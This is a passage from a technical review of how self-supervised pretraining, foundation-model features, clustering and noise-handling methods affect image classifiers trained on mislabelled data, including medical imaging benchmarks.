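| 50% symmetric | 74.2% | 76.1% | 73.6% | 76.1% | 68.0% |
| 80% symmetric | 61.3% | 67.4% | 60.8% | 64.2% | 60.8% |
| 90% symmetric | 31.0% | 58.5% | 33.4% | 54.1% | 54.6% |
| 95% symmetric | not tested | 38.0% | not tested | 42.6% | 42.1% |
| 40% class-dependent | 72.4% | 75.1% | 77.5% | 77.6% | 54.8% |

At 90% label noise, the pretrained network reached 54.6% accuracy without a noise-handling method. DivideMix added about four points, and ELR+ added nothing. The ELR+ comparison is fairer because both networks were ResNet-34, while DivideMix used a smaller, 18-layer network. A pretrained ResNet-50 with DivideMix reached 63.9%.

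At 50% noise, the noise-handling method helped more than pretraining did. ELR+ added about eight points to the pretrained network, while pretraining added only 2.5 points to ELR+. An ordinary warm-up still works fairly well with half the labels redrawn, so pretraining has less to improve.

On CIFAR-10 with a nominal 90% label noise, pretraining raised DivideMix's accuracy from 75.4% to 93.4%. Cross-entropy with mixup reached 85.8% after the same pretraining. At 95% noise, pretrained DivideMix reached 87.7%, 15 points above cross-entropy with mixup. Noise handling remained useful on CIFAR-10 at noise rates where it added little on CIFAR-100.

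Zheltonozhskii and colleagues estimated how much accuracy a pretrained network still loses when wrong labels have to be detected during training. On CIFAR-100, they trained MixMatch with only the correct labels and treated all other images as unlabelled. With SimCLR pretraining, MixMatch reached 71.9% at 80% noise and 66.1% at 90%. DivideMix with the same pretraining peaked at 71.7% and 64.3%, so even perfect detection of the wrong labels would have added less than two points.

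### Class-dependent noise and web images

Pretraining added little under class-dependent noise. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, ELR+ scored 77.5% without pretraining and 77.6% with it. Even with pretraining, cross-entropy with mixup peaked at only 65.2% and finished at 54.8%. On CIFAR-10, pretraining lowered DivideMix's final accuracy from 92.1% to 90.8%. Peak accuracy was almost the same (93.4% and 93.5%), so the pretrained network lost more accuracy late in training. ELR+ improved slightly with pretraining on the same data, from 93.0% to 93.8%.

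Researchers usually start from ImageNet weights when training on Clothing-1M, the set of shopping photographs. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues reached 72.1% with plain cross-entropy from SimCLR weights, compared with 69.2% from ImageNet weights. With ELR+, the advantage disappeared, as SimCLR gave 74.58% and ImageNet 74.81%. Barlow Twins did better still with cross-entropy, at 73.0%, but ELR+ improved this by only half a point. Pretraining on the shopping photographs can therefore replace ImageNet's labelled images, but the weights that gave better results with cross-entropy did not give better results with ELR+.

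ImageNet weights can also reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-100 at 80% noise, they lowered ELR+'s accuracy from 60.8% to 48.6%. They improved DivideMix's warm-up, but the method failed almost as soon as it began sorting images by whether their labels seemed correct, because its losses on correct and wrong labels were by then nearly the same. Changing the settings did not fix this.

The clearest gain on real label errors was on mini-WebVision, which has about 61,000 Google images in 50 classes and an estimated noise rate of 20%. SimCLR pretraining raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with DivideMix from 76.3% to 79.4% on WebVision's validation images, and from 74.4% to 78.6% on ImageNet's.

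### Contrastive learning during supervised training

Later methods gained less from pretraining on mini-WebVision, according to published results collected by Sun and colleagues. The scores below are for ResNet-50 on WebVision's validation images.

| Method | Without label-free pretraining | With it | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 76.3% | 79.4% | 3.1 |
| CMW-Net-SL | 78.1% | 80.4% | 2.4 |
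| DivideMix-GM | 78.5% | 80.2% | 1.7 |

Sun and colleagues' own method, Jo-SNC, reached 82.3%. It trains the network on the labels and on a contrastive task similar to MoCo's at the same time, so learning from the images alone no longer has to be a separate stage. To decide whether to rely on an image's label, it also checks whether the image's nearest neighbours appear to have correct labels.

### Pretrained features as a guide to wrong labels

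XMix uses a pretrained encoder to choose training labels instead of initializing the classifier with its weights. The encoder is DINOv2, fine-tuned on the target dataset. XMix finds each image's ten nearest neighbours in the encoder's features. When DivideMix or a similar method selects an image as correctly labelled, XMix also selects any neighbours with the same label. It searches twice as many neighbours for the class with the fewest selected images. Each unselected image then receives a pseudo-label based on the classifier's predictions for its neighbours.

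On CIFAR-10 with nominal 90% label noise, this raised DivideMix's accuracy from 76.0% to 91.2%. Without the extra trusted labels, accuracy was 82.3%, so those labels accounted for more of the gain than the new pseudo-labels did. Replacing DINOv2 with SimCLR gave 87.2%.

At the same noise rate, XMix kept 99% of the correct labels, up from 77%, but it also kept more wrong ones, and the share of kept labels that were correct fell from 39% to 26%. If DivideMix keeps a cat image labelled "dog", XMix will also keep similar cat images with the same wrong label, so errors shared by similar images would be more likely to spread than random ones.

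Starting from pretrained weights helped DivideMix more on CIFAR-100. At a nominal noise rate of 90%, XMix raised DivideMix's accuracy from 31.5% to 38.8%, while Contrast to Divide reached a peak of 58.7%. But XMix made a much larger difference to ProMix, a later method that also selects low-loss examples. The table below compares these results with those of other methods under symmetric noise, mostly using peak accuracy.

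| Method, CIFAR-100 | Use of features learned without the noisy labels | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | None | 77.3% | 74.6% | 60.2% | 31.5% |
| Contrast to Divide, with DivideMix | SimCLR weights at the start | 78.7% | 76.4% | 67.8% | 58.7% |
| ProMix | None | 82.6% | 80.1% | 69.4% | 42.9% |
| XMix, with ProMix | DINOv2 features for finding neighbours | 82.6% | 80.3% | 75.2% | 68.0% |
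| STCT | SimCLR weights at the start | 78.4% | 76.5% | 72.1% | 69.3% |

The DINOv2 features raised ProMix's accuracy by 25 points at 90% noise but did not raise it at 20%. They also helped little with human labeling errors, raising accuracy from 96.3% to 96.4% on the worst labels of CIFAR-10N and from 73.8% to 74.2% on CIFAR-100N. Even without these features, ProMix scored more than 18 points above plain cross-entropy on both datasets, so noise handling is very effective against human labeling errors, unlike SimCLR pretraining alone.

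*Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes STCT, which has the highest score in the table at 90% noise. STCT extracts features with a SimCLR encoder and splits the noisy training set at random into two halves. It fits a linear model to one half, then adjusts that half's labels so that the model better predicts the noisy labels of the other half. After many such splits, it trains the encoder further on the labels it now classes as reliable, treating the remaining images as unlabelled, and repeats the process.

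Noisy labels can be used to check the corrections as long as errors depend only on the class and stay below the flipping threshold. On CIFAR-10, the noisy half was about as useful for this as 1,500 to 3,000 clean images. Wang and colleagues did not run STCT without pretraining, and they used a wider network than the other methods in the table used, so it is unclear how much SimCLR contributed.

### Help from CLIP

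Some recent methods use CLIP to find reliable labels. CLIP learned from image captions, which often name the objects in an image, and it can classify new images from the class names alone. Any gain from using CLIP is therefore not evidence for label-free pretraining.

*CANNE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen CLIP encoder to choose a small set of trusted images before training begins. It calculates class probabilities both by matching each image with descriptions of the classes and by training a linear classifier on CLIP's features with the noisy labels. It selects an image only if both sets of probabilities support its label. The selected images keep their labels throughout training with ANNE, an existing method that also checks labels against an image's neighbours.

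On CIFAR-10 with a nominal noise rate of 90%, CLIP selected about 8,000 images, 97.7% of them correctly labelled. Adding this selection step to ANNE raised its average peak accuracy from 95.1% to 96.1%. On CIFAR-100, the step added less than one point at noise rates up to 80%. At 90%, the combined method, CANNE, scored 60.3%, below the 66.4% published for ANNE alone. Of the selected labels, 95% were correct, but one class had only nine selected images.

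Part of the deficit may come from differences in how Jin and colleagues trained ANNE, rather than from CLIP. When they used the same trusted images only during the warm-up, accuracy was 40.1%, far below the published score for ANNE without CLIP.

The CLIP encoder they used correctly classified 62.6% of the CIFAR-100 images from descriptions of the classes, which is more than CANNE achieved after training at 90% noise. A larger CLIP encoder reached 75.8%, higher than any score in the table above at that noise rate. When almost all the labels are wrong and the classes are everyday objects, ignoring the labels can work better than trying to repair them. This is less likely to work for specialised images that CLIP's training captions rarely describe. *TecoPrompt* (2026) belongs to another line of work, which keeps CLIP's encoder frozen and learns only the text prompts.

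### Noise handling with pretrained networks

A pretrained network can still benefit greatly from noise handling. Zhang and colleagues developed IDO, a method that tracks how often a network disagrees with each label. In their comparison, they started every method from a pretrained network and trained it for 15 epochs. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

| Noise | Plain training | ELR | DivideMix | IDO |
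|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 75.5% | 80.9% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| 40% symmetric | 59.4% | 78.2% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| 60% symmetric | 41.1% | 73.9% | 80.7% | 81.4% |
| 40% class-dependent | 53.4% | 75.6% | 66.6% | 78.2% |
| 40% instance-dependent | 58.8% | 79.7% | 81.3% | 83.8% |

Under symmetric noise, plain training scored close to 1 − η, the accuracy of a network that copies the label noise. Starting from pretrained weights did not prevent this, even with only 15 epochs of training. DivideMix nearly doubled the accuracy at 60% noise, but it did much worse than ELR under class-dependent noise.

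IDO fits a two-part mixture to the number of disagreements for each image and uses it to estimate the probability that the label is correct. The higher that probability, the more the network learns from the label and the less from its own prediction. If an image appears to lie near a class boundary, IDO also gives more weight to agreement between the network's predictions for two altered views of it. Without this agreement term, accuracy under class-dependent noise fell from 78.2% to 70.4%.

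IDO also outperformed a CLIP-based method, DeFT, on real label errors. With a ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer, it scored 81.4% on CIFAR-100N, while DeFT scored 79.1% with a CLIP encoder of the same design. On mini-WebVision, the scores were 86.0% and 85.2%. IDO trains only one network, so on a ViT-B/16 each epoch took 458 seconds, compared with 1,596 for DivideMix, and used less than half as much memory.

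A small set of clean labels is an alternative to label-free pretraining. In *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026) set aside 5,000 correctly labelled CIFAR images, a tenth of the training set. One head of their network learns to predict the noisy labels, then predicts what noisy labels the clean images might have received. This gives them pairs of noisy and correct labels, which they use to train a small network that corrects the labels in the rest of the dataset. The correction steps take about 1% of the training time, but someone has to check the 5,000 labels first.

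## Five medical image datasets and eight pretraining methods

Medical datasets are often small, their classes may differ only in subtle details, and ultrasound scans look very different from ImageNet photographs. Khanal and colleagues tested whether label-free pretraining still helps under these conditions by pretraining networks with eight methods on five medical datasets, then training them on noisy labels. Contrastive methods did best on all five datasets under symmetric noise, but pretraining helped much less when the noise was class-dependent.

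### The datasets and the training procedure

| Dataset | Images | Training images | Classes | Flipping threshold, symmetric noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCT-CRC-HE-100K | Microscope images of colorectal tissue | 100,000 | 9 | 89% |
| MURA | X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders | 36,808 | 7 | 86% |
| COVID-QU-Ex | Chest X-rays | 27,132 | 3 | 67% |
| DermNet | Photographs of skin conditions | 15,557 | 23 | 96% |
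| Maternal-fetal US | Ultrasound scans from pregnancies | 7,129 | 6 | 83% |

The classes in MURA are body parts, such as elbow or hand. Those in COVID-QU-Ex are COVID-19, other chest infections and normal lungs.

Khanal and colleagues treated the original labels as correct and added errors to the training set, at symmetric noise rates of 50% to 80% and class-dependent rates of 30% to 70%. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on each dataset's own images, then trained the whole network on the noisy labels with Co-teaching or DivideMix, both of which use high loss to identify labels that are probably wrong. The results therefore show how much pretraining helps when combined with a noise-handling method, not with plain cross-entropy training. They averaged the F1 scores of the classes with equal weight, so rare classes counted as much as common ones. They published these averages as curves, which show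 the ranking of the methods more clearly than the size of the differences between them.

### The eight methods

Three of the methods use pretext tasks: rotation prediction, Jigsaw and JigMag. Jigsaw cuts an image into a three-by-three grid and shuffles the pieces into one of 1,000 preset orders, which the network must identify. JigMag is a similar puzzle made from nine views of the image at different magnifications. Its inventors designed it for tissue images, which have no consistent overall shape to piece together.

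The team counted Barlow Twins as a contrastive method, along with SimCLR and MoCo v2.

The other two methods are generative. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each image into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from a sample. BigBiGAN trains a generator that turns random numbers into images and an encoder that turns real images into numbers. A third network learns to distinguish the generator's pairs of images and numbers from the encoder's, while the first two learn to make the pairs harder to distinguish. After pretraining, Khanal and colleagues kept only the encoder.

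The contrastive methods trained for 300 to 800 epochs and rotation prediction for 150. Contrastive pretraining kept improving with more epochs, but training the other methods for too long made their features worse. The team chose when to stop the generative methods by looking at the images they produced, and the epoch with the best images may not have had the best encoder.

### Separating difficulty from size

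A network might do badly on DermNet because skin conditions are hard to tell apart, because there are 23 of them, or because it has few examples of each. To separate these causes, Khanal and colleagues merged the classes of every dataset into three and drew 7,000 training images from each. They trained a ResNet-18 with plain cross-entropy on six such samples per dataset and tested it on the full test set with the same merged classes. DermNet had the lowest scores and MURA the highest, and this ranking held when the team varied the number of classes or the number of training images, from 1,000 images upwards.

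The six samples from the ultrasound dataset overlap almost entirely. The dataset has only 7,129 training images, so any two samples of 7,000 share at least 6,871 of them. Close agreement between those runs would be weak evidence of how the result might change with new patients.

Merging classes can also make a dataset harder. The team used ChatGPT to group DermNet's skin conditions into three classes, one of which contains melanoma, hair loss, nail fungus and nine other conditions. A network has to learn several unrelated appearances for that class, while MURA's merged classes each cover neighbouring body parts. Still, DermNet also came last on a measure that compares the distance between classes with the spread within them, using features from a network trained on all five datasets. The order of the other four datasets varied between measures.

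### Why the hardest dataset looked the most robust

Using the same samples and merged classes, the team scored how well each dataset withstood label noise:

R = (number of noise rates) / Σ (F₀ − F_η),

where F₀ is the F1 score with clean labels and F_η the score at noise rate η. R is one divided by the average loss, so a higher value means that noise cost fewer points. DermNet had the highest R and COVID-QU-Ex the lowest. All the datasets had three classes in this test, so the difference cannot come from their flipping thresholds.

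But a network that scores poorly with clean labels has fewer points to lose. Suppose label noise lowers the score from 0.95 to an average of 0.70 on one dataset, and from 0.50 to 0.35 on another. R is 4 for the first and 6.7 for the second, so the second looks more robust. If each dataset has three equally common classes, though, guessing scores about 0.33, so the network keeps about 60% of its lead over guessing on the first dataset and only 10% on the second.

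Khanal and colleagues acknowledge that DermNet's low starting score helps explain its ranking. They also found that performance on DermNet fell linearly as noise increased, while on the other datasets it dropped abruptly beyond a certain noise rate. The starting score may not explain this difference.

### Results under symmetric noise

With both Co-teaching and DivideMix, the best pretraining method on every dataset was contrastive. Barlow Twins did best on the tissue images and on DermNet, MoCo v2 did best on MURA, and MoCo v2 and SimCLR shared first place on the chest X-rays and ultrasound scans. Rotation prediction also improved on training from scratch, but the two puzzle tasks did poorly. Starting from a VAE or BigBiGAN encoder was worse than starting from random weights. The team thought this was probably because features learned for producing images are a poor fit for classification.

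The puzzles had looked more useful in *Improving Medical Image Classification in Noisy Labels Using only Self-supervised Pretraining* (Khanal, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of the tissue images and chest X-rays that also tested plain cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, Jigsaw and JigMag both raised final accuracy on the tissue images at noise rates of 60% to 80%. On the chest X-rays, they clearly improved both peak and final accuracy at 50% and 60%. But with Co-teaching and DivideMix, starting from either puzzle lowered accuracy on the tissue images. A pretraining method that helps ordinary training may therefore not help a noise-handling method.

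In the same study, SimCLR did worse than training from scratch on chest X-rays at noise rates of 70% and 80%. Khanal and colleagues suggested that SimCLR's heavy image alterations might hide subtle signs of disease, but said this needed further study. A simpler explanation is that both rates are above the flipping threshold, so the correct label is no longer the most common one. With three classes and 70% noise, 30% of COVID-19 images are labeled correctly and 35% carry each of the two wrong labels. A network with good features can learn this pattern and so avoid the true class, while one with poor features stays closer to guessing. Pretrained networks also scored below chance at these rates in the 2024 experiments, and no method that relies on the most common label could have done well.

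Some pretraining methods that reconstruct images can help, despite the poor results for generative methods. In *Investigating the Robustness of Vision Transformers against Label Noise*, Khanal, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) found that two reconstruction methods, MAE and SimMIM, improved the performance of Vision Transformers on the tissue images and chest X-rays, especially their peak accuracy. With Co-teaching, MAE gave a small transformer a statistically significant advantage at every noise rate tested on the tissue images (40% to 80%), and at 40% to 60% on the chest X-rays.

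Part of this gain reflects a weak starting point. Without pretraining, the small transformer did significantly worse than ResNet-18 on the tissue images at noise rates of 50% to 80%. The type of image may matter too. *Pretext Matters* (2026) describes research on ordinary photographs in which reconstructing pixels worked well for clear images but led networks to model random variation when the images themselves were noisy.

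### Classes that disappear from the predictions

When Khanal and colleagues trained with Co-teaching from random weights, the network never predicted some of the classes in COVID-QU-Ex and DermNet. When they started from the best pretrained encoder, it predicted all the missing classes in COVID-QU-Ex and most of those in DermNet.

Co-teaching probably loses some classes because it keeps the images with the lowest losses. If the network learns one class first, images from the other classes have higher losses, so Co-teaching discards more of them and the network has less chance to learn those classes. In the 2023 study, the images selected from COVID-QU-Ex came mostly from one class, although the three classes are nearly equal in size. Pretraining can help the network learn the classes more evenly from the start, since the pretrained features already separate them to some extent.

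Good features are not enough to prevent damage from label noise when class sizes are very uneven. Li and Wang trained small classifiers on frozen DINOv2 features of ISIC2019, a set of 25,331 skin images in which the most common class is 54 times the size of the rarest. With 40% class-dependent noise, Co-teaching never correctly identified an image from three of the eight classes, including squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Its overall accuracy was still 68.1%, but its average accuracy per class was only 35.1%, compared with 53.6% for plain cross-entropy. Co-teaching failed in the same way with two other encoders. On a more balanced set of blood-cell images, it reached 94.1% accuracy.

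### Class-dependent noise

For class-dependent noise, Khanal and colleagues treated their merged classes as groups of conditions that people might confuse. They gave each mislabelled image the label of another class in its group, with every alternative equally likely. The flipping threshold for a group of s + 1 classes is therefore s/(s + 1).

| Dataset | Sizes of the groups with errors | Flipping threshold for each group |
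|---|---|---|
| COVID-QU-Ex | 2 | 50% |
| MURA | 2, 2, 3 | 50%, 50%, 67% |
| NCT-CRC-HE-100K | 2, 3, 4 | 50%, 67%, 75% |
| Maternal-fetal US | 4 | 75% |
| DermNet | 4, 7, 12 | 75%, 86%, 92% |

In the chest X-ray dataset, the noise swaps labels between COVID-19 and other infections but leaves the labels of normal images unchanged. A noise rate of 50% in the two infection classes mislabels only 34% of the whole dataset, but the labels no longer indicate which type of infection an image shows.

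Pretraining gave smaller gains under this noise than under symmetric noise, except on DermNet, where it still helped noticeably. DermNet's large groups make its noise almost symmetric. In the other datasets, many tested rates were at or above the threshold for at least one group, and better features cannot help such a group. The thresholds don't fully explain the smaller gains, because every tested rate was below the threshold for the ultrasound scans.

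Symmetric noise can do more harm than class-dependent noise. In Li and Wang's experiments on ISIC2019 at a noise rate of 40%, plain cross-entropy averaged 45.4% per class under symmetric noise and 53.6% under class-dependent noise. The difference in class sizes probably explains this. ISIC2019 has 12,875 images of ordinary moles and 239 of dermatofibroma, a harmless skin growth. If symmetric noise mislabels 40% of the moles and spreads them evenly over the seven other classes, about 736 end up labelled as dermatofibroma, about five times the number of correct labels left in that class. Errors that move only between similar classes can add fewer wrong labels to a rare class.

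### ImageNet weights and in-domain pretraining

On DermNet, ImageNet weights gave better results than any of the eight methods trained on DermNet's own images. Khanal and colleagues suggest that this is because DermNet has fewer images than the tissue and bone datasets, and because its pictures are colour photographs like those in ImageNet.

The ultrasound dataset is less than half the size of DermNet, but contrastive pretraining on the ultrasound images beat ImageNet weights. So for these two datasets, similarity to ImageNet mattered more than the number of images.

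Combining ImageNet weights with MoCo v2 pretraining worked better than using either alone. The team started MoCo v2 from ImageNet weights, continued pretraining on DermNet, and then trained with Co-teaching under class-dependent noise. They tested the combination only on DermNet, but Szczecina and colleagues found a similar benefit in their segmentation experiments, which also had few training images.

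### Frozen encoders and foundation models

Khanal and colleagues also froze all but the last two convolutional layers of the encoder and trained with Co-teaching under symmetric noise. Networks with fully trainable encoders did better on every dataset. Freezing hurt performance most after pretraining with the puzzle tasks and generative methods. These had prepared the images differently, so the frozen layers had not been trained on images in the form used for classification.

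Yu, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Fine-tuning of Vision Foundation Model for Medical Image Classification*, found the opposite with DINOv2, a foundation model (a large pretrained network intended for many uses). On four medical datasets with symmetric noise rates from 10% to 60%, a linear probe on the frozen encoder beat full training in 15 of 16 comparisons.

They also tried their own method, CUFIT, and an adapter, which is a small set of trainable weights added inside a frozen encoder. In CUFIT, a linear probe learns from all the images, a first adapter learns only from images whose labels match the probe's predictions, and a second adapter learns only from those whose labels match the first adapter's predictions. The second adapter makes the final predictions.

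| Training labels | Full training | Linear probe | Adapter | CUFIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 40% noise | 56.1% | 71.0% | 54.9% | 79.1% |
| Retinas, 40% noise | 69.9% | 79.5% | 77.2% | 81.6% |
| Blood cells, 40% noise | 91.8% | 95.8% | 69.3% | 98.3% |
| Abdominal organs, 40% noise | 72.1% | 79.9% | 63.8% | 91.6% |
| Retinas, real label errors | 27.5% | 59.0% | 62.3% | 64.4% |

The two findings are compatible. Khanal and colleagues used Co-teaching, which removes many wrong labels before they can affect a trainable encoder. Yu and colleagues used plain cross-entropy for full training and ran it for 100 epochs, which gave the network time to memorise the wrong labels. Even at 10% noise, though, full training reached only 66.5% on the skin lesions, compared with 75.6% for the probe, so label noise explains only part of the gap.

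The last row of the table suggests that results with artificial noise may not carry over to real label errors. Its training set is Kaggle-EyePACS, which has 35,126 retinal photographs with an estimated 30% to 40% of their labels wrong. CUFIT beat the plain adapter by 24 points on skin lesions with 40% artificial noise, but by only two points on these real errors. The adapter also beat the probe here, whereas the probe did better on all four datasets with 40% artificial noise.

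A foundation model trained on medical images does not necessarily resist label noise better than a general one. Li and Wang compared frozen features from DINOv2 with those from BiomedCLIP, which was trained on 15 million captioned biomedical images. On ISIC2019 with 40% class-dependent noise, plain cross-entropy averaged 53.6% per class with DINOv2, 51.8% with BiomedCLIP, and 46.0% with an ImageNet ResNet-50.

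In Li and Wang's tests, selecting images by low loss yielded a higher share of correct labels than CUFIT's rule of selecting images whose label agrees with the model's prediction. When each rule selected the same number of images at 40% symmetric noise, 95.2% of the low-loss images had correct labels, compared with 82.2% of those chosen by agreement. Under class-dependent noise, where errors fall between similar classes, the figures were closer, at 82.2% and 79.2%. Li and Wang still recommend the agreement rule, arguing that loss is an unreliable guide to wrong labels when the encoder is frozen because the losses of correct and wrong labels overlap by 53% to 61%.

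### Noise handling with real medical label errors

In the 2024 study, Khanal and colleagues tested pretraining only with Co-teaching and DivideMix, both of which can do worse than ordinary training when medical labels contain real errors. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten noise-handling methods using ResNet-50. In one of its datasets, DRTiD, community health workers labelled the 1,600 training photographs of retinas, and an expert consensus provided the test labels. In another, CheXpert, software extracted the chest X-ray training labels from medical reports, and radiologists labelled the test images.

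| Method | DRTiD, final accuracy | CheXpert, final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 46.4% | 37.1% |
| Co-teaching | 38.3% | 35.3% |
| DivideMix | 41.1% | 21.2% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 56.0% | 40.5% |
| DISC | 45.2% | 31.4% |
| DISC, modified | 57.2% | 40.7% |

Symmetric cross-entropy, which changes the loss formula instead of selecting images, did best of the original ten methods on both datasets. DISC, which selects and relabels images according to the network's confidence, did well on healthy retinas in DRTiD but had almost no success with any stage of disease. Co-teaching failed completely on the two most severe stages.

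Ma and colleagues then modified DISC by giving each class its own selection threshold, softening the labels during the warm-up, and adding a loss term that limits the effect of wrong labels. Final accuracy rose by 12 points on DRTiD and 9 on CheXpert. They made all three changes together, so the gains do not show how much the class thresholds contributed.

Stopping early worked even better on DRTiD. Plain cross-entropy reached 59.4% when the team kept the epoch that scored best on 400 held-out images with noisy labels. That beat all ten methods and the modified DISC when the team chose their epochs the same way. On CheXpert, plain cross-entropy reached only 34.3% with this way of choosing the epoch, while the modified DISC reached 41.2%.

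## Replacing or correcting labels with clusters

Clustering sorts images into groups with similar features and needs no labels. Researchers have used the groups as a pretraining task, as a complete substitute for labels, and as a way to outvote wrong labels. None of these uses depends on any single label being right. But clustering also makes mistakes, which tend to affect images that look alike.

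### Clusters as a pretraining task

Mathilde Caron and colleagues introduced two pretraining methods based on clusters, DeepCluster in 2018 and SwAV in 2020. DeepCluster repeats these steps:

1. The encoder computes the features of every image.
2. The k-means algorithm assigns each image to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
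3. The encoder and a new head learn to predict each image's cluster number, as if it were a class label.

The cluster numbers are pseudo-labels, and their quality depends on the features used to form the clusters. *SCAN* (Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende et al., 2020) points out that an encoder with random weights has not learned to recognise objects, so the early clusters may form around colour or texture. Training on those clusters then reinforces the mistake.

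SwAV assigns images to clusters during training, one batch at a time:

1. The program makes two altered views of each image.
2. It compares each view's features with a set of learned cluster centres.
3. It assigns the views to centres while keeping the groups about equal in size, so that the encoder cannot put every image in one cluster.
4. The encoder learns to predict the assignment of one view from the other.

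*Label Noise Resiliency with Self-supervised Representations* (Vaseqi, Amara and Rangrej, 2021) compared SwAV with four other methods on CIFAR-10. SimCLR and MoCo are contrastive, while BYOL and SimSiam train a network to represent views of the same image similarly, without comparing them with other images. The team pretrained a ResNet-18 with each method for 200 epochs, froze its weights, and trained a linear head on noisy labels.

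| Pretraining | Clean labels | 40% symmetric noise | Loss, in points | 40% class-dependent noise | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 81.9% | 77.1% | 4.9 | 80.1% | 1.9 |
| BYOL | 67.3% | 61.1% | 6.2 | 64.1% | 3.2 |
| SimSiam | 80.5% | 73.9% | 6.6 | 78.2% | 2.3 |
| SwAV | 66.7% | 60.1% | 6.6 | 63.4% | 3.4 |
| MoCo | 83.6% | 75.8% | 7.8 | 80.1% | 3.5 |

SwAV had the lowest accuracy and lost about as much to noise as most of the others, so learning from clusters gave no extra protection here. Its encoder was probably undertrained. *PEC-CDC* (Li, 2026) lists published results for the same type of network in which, with clean labels, SwAV reached 89.2% and BYOL 92.6%.

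The stated noise rates are also probably too high. Under the team's definition of symmetric noise, a rate of 90% leaves nothing to learn, yet the five heads scored between 47% and 60%. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the losses because every method trained on the same noisy labels.

MoCo's weakness came at least partly from the temperature τ in its contrastive loss, which was 0.1, compared with 0.5 for SimCLR. MoCo resisted noise best at τ = 0.5.

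### SCAN: clusters in place of labels

Van Gansbeke and colleagues designed SCAN to classify images with no labels at all. It learns the features first and forms the clusters afterwards, so the clusters do not depend on an untrained encoder:

1. Pretrain an encoder, usually with SimCLR.
2. Find each image's 20 nearest neighbours in the encoder's features. Most belong to the same class as the image.
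3. Add a head with one output per cluster, and train the network to give each image and its neighbours the same confident answer.
4. Select the images that the network assigns to a cluster with a probability above 0.99. Train on heavily altered versions of them, with the cluster number as the label, and add more images as the network becomes confident about them.

The loss in step 3 is

−(1/n) Σₓ Σₖ log⟨p(x), p(k)⟩ + λ Σ_c p̄_c log p̄_c,

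where p(x) holds the cluster probabilities for image x, p(k) holds those for one of its neighbours, and p̄_c is the average probability of cluster c over the dataset. Take two clusters and an image with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If its neighbour has the same probabilities, the product is 0.82 and the loss for the pair is 0.20. If the neighbour's probabilities are the other way round, the product is 0.18 and the loss is 1.71. Two undecided images, with 0.5 for each cluster, give a loss of 0.69, so the network gains by being both consistent and confident.

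The second term is lowest when all clusters are equally large. It stops the network from putting everything in one cluster, but it is a poor fit for datasets whose classes differ greatly in size.

Using five neighbours per image raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 79.3%, from 56.3% when the network was trained only to give the same prediction for altered views of the same image. With the standard 20 neighbours, accuracy averaged 81.8% after step 3 and 87.6% after step 4. The same network trained on all the correct labels reached 93.8%.

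Clustering algorithms number their clusters but don't identify which class each one represents. To score the clusters, researchers use the true labels to find the one-to-one match between clusters and classes that gives the highest accuracy. Using the clusters as a classifier still requires some labels to name them, though far fewer than ordinary training does.

### Why accuracy can stay flat as noise rises

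When the only available labels are noisy, each image can be relabeled with the most common label in its cluster. Wrong labels affect the result only if they change which label is most common. Otherwise, the accuracy of the new labels equals the cluster purity at any noise rate. Cluster purity is the share of images that belong to the most common true class of their cluster.

Take a cluster of 5,000 images in a ten-class dataset with a purity of 88%. It contains 4,400 cats and 600 other images, spread evenly over the other nine classes. Symmetric noise gives 60% of all the images a wrong label. The votes for "cat" are

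4,400 × 0.4 + 600 × 0.6/9 = 1,800,

and each other class gets about 355. Chance would typically change this lead of more than 1,400 votes by about 50, so the cluster is almost certain to be named correctly. Relabelling all 5,000 images as cats cuts the share of wrong labels from 60% to 12%.

As with ambiguous images, symmetric noise shrinks the most common class's lead over every other class by the same factor, so that class remains the most common until the noise rate η is close to the flipping threshold.

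Replacing labels with clusters reduces noise only when the share of wrong labels is above one minus the cluster's purity. If only 5% of the original labels were wrong, relabelling a cluster with 88% purity would raise that share to 12%.

In *ScanMix*, Sachdeva, Cordeiro and colleagues (2021) compared SCAN with supervised training on noisy CIFAR-10 labels. They made symmetric noise by redrawing labels from all ten classes. The SCAN score is the same in every row because SCAN never used the labels.

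| Nominal noise rate | Cross-entropy, peak | Cross-entropy, final | DivideMix, peak | SCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 86.8% | 82.7% | 96.1% | 81.6% |
| 50% symmetric | 79.4% | 57.9% | 94.6% | 81.6% |
| 80% symmetric | 62.9% | 26.1% | 93.2% | 81.6% |
| 90% symmetric | 42.7% | 16.8% | 76.0% | 81.6% |
| 40% class-dependent | 85.0% | 72.3% | 93.4% | 81.6% |

Ignoring the labels beat plain cross-entropy once half of them had been redrawn, but it beat DivideMix only when 90% had been. When Sachdeva and colleagues reran SCAN, it scored 77.5%. The 81.6% in the table is close to what Van Gansbeke and colleagues report before the self-labelling step. Their full method scored 87.6%, which would also have slightly exceeded the peak accuracy of plain cross-entropy at 20% noise.

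The comparison doesn't work for CIFAR-100. Sachdeva and colleagues report a score of 44.0% for SCAN there, but this appears to be for 20 broad groups of classes, while the supervised networks had to choose among all 100 classes.

### Clustering accuracy since SCAN

Later methods have largely closed the gap on CIFAR-10. Duan, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptor for Triggering Semi-Supervised Learning...*, collected published scores and added their own method, ASD, which starts a semi-supervised method without any labels:

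1. Pick a few dozen images and treat each one as a class of its own.
2. Train a classifier on these single-image classes and apply it to the other images.
3. Count how often its prediction for an image switches from one of these classes to another between epochs. Frequent switching means that the two classes are similar.
4. Group similar classes until there is one group per cluster, and use the groups as labels for the semi-supervised method.

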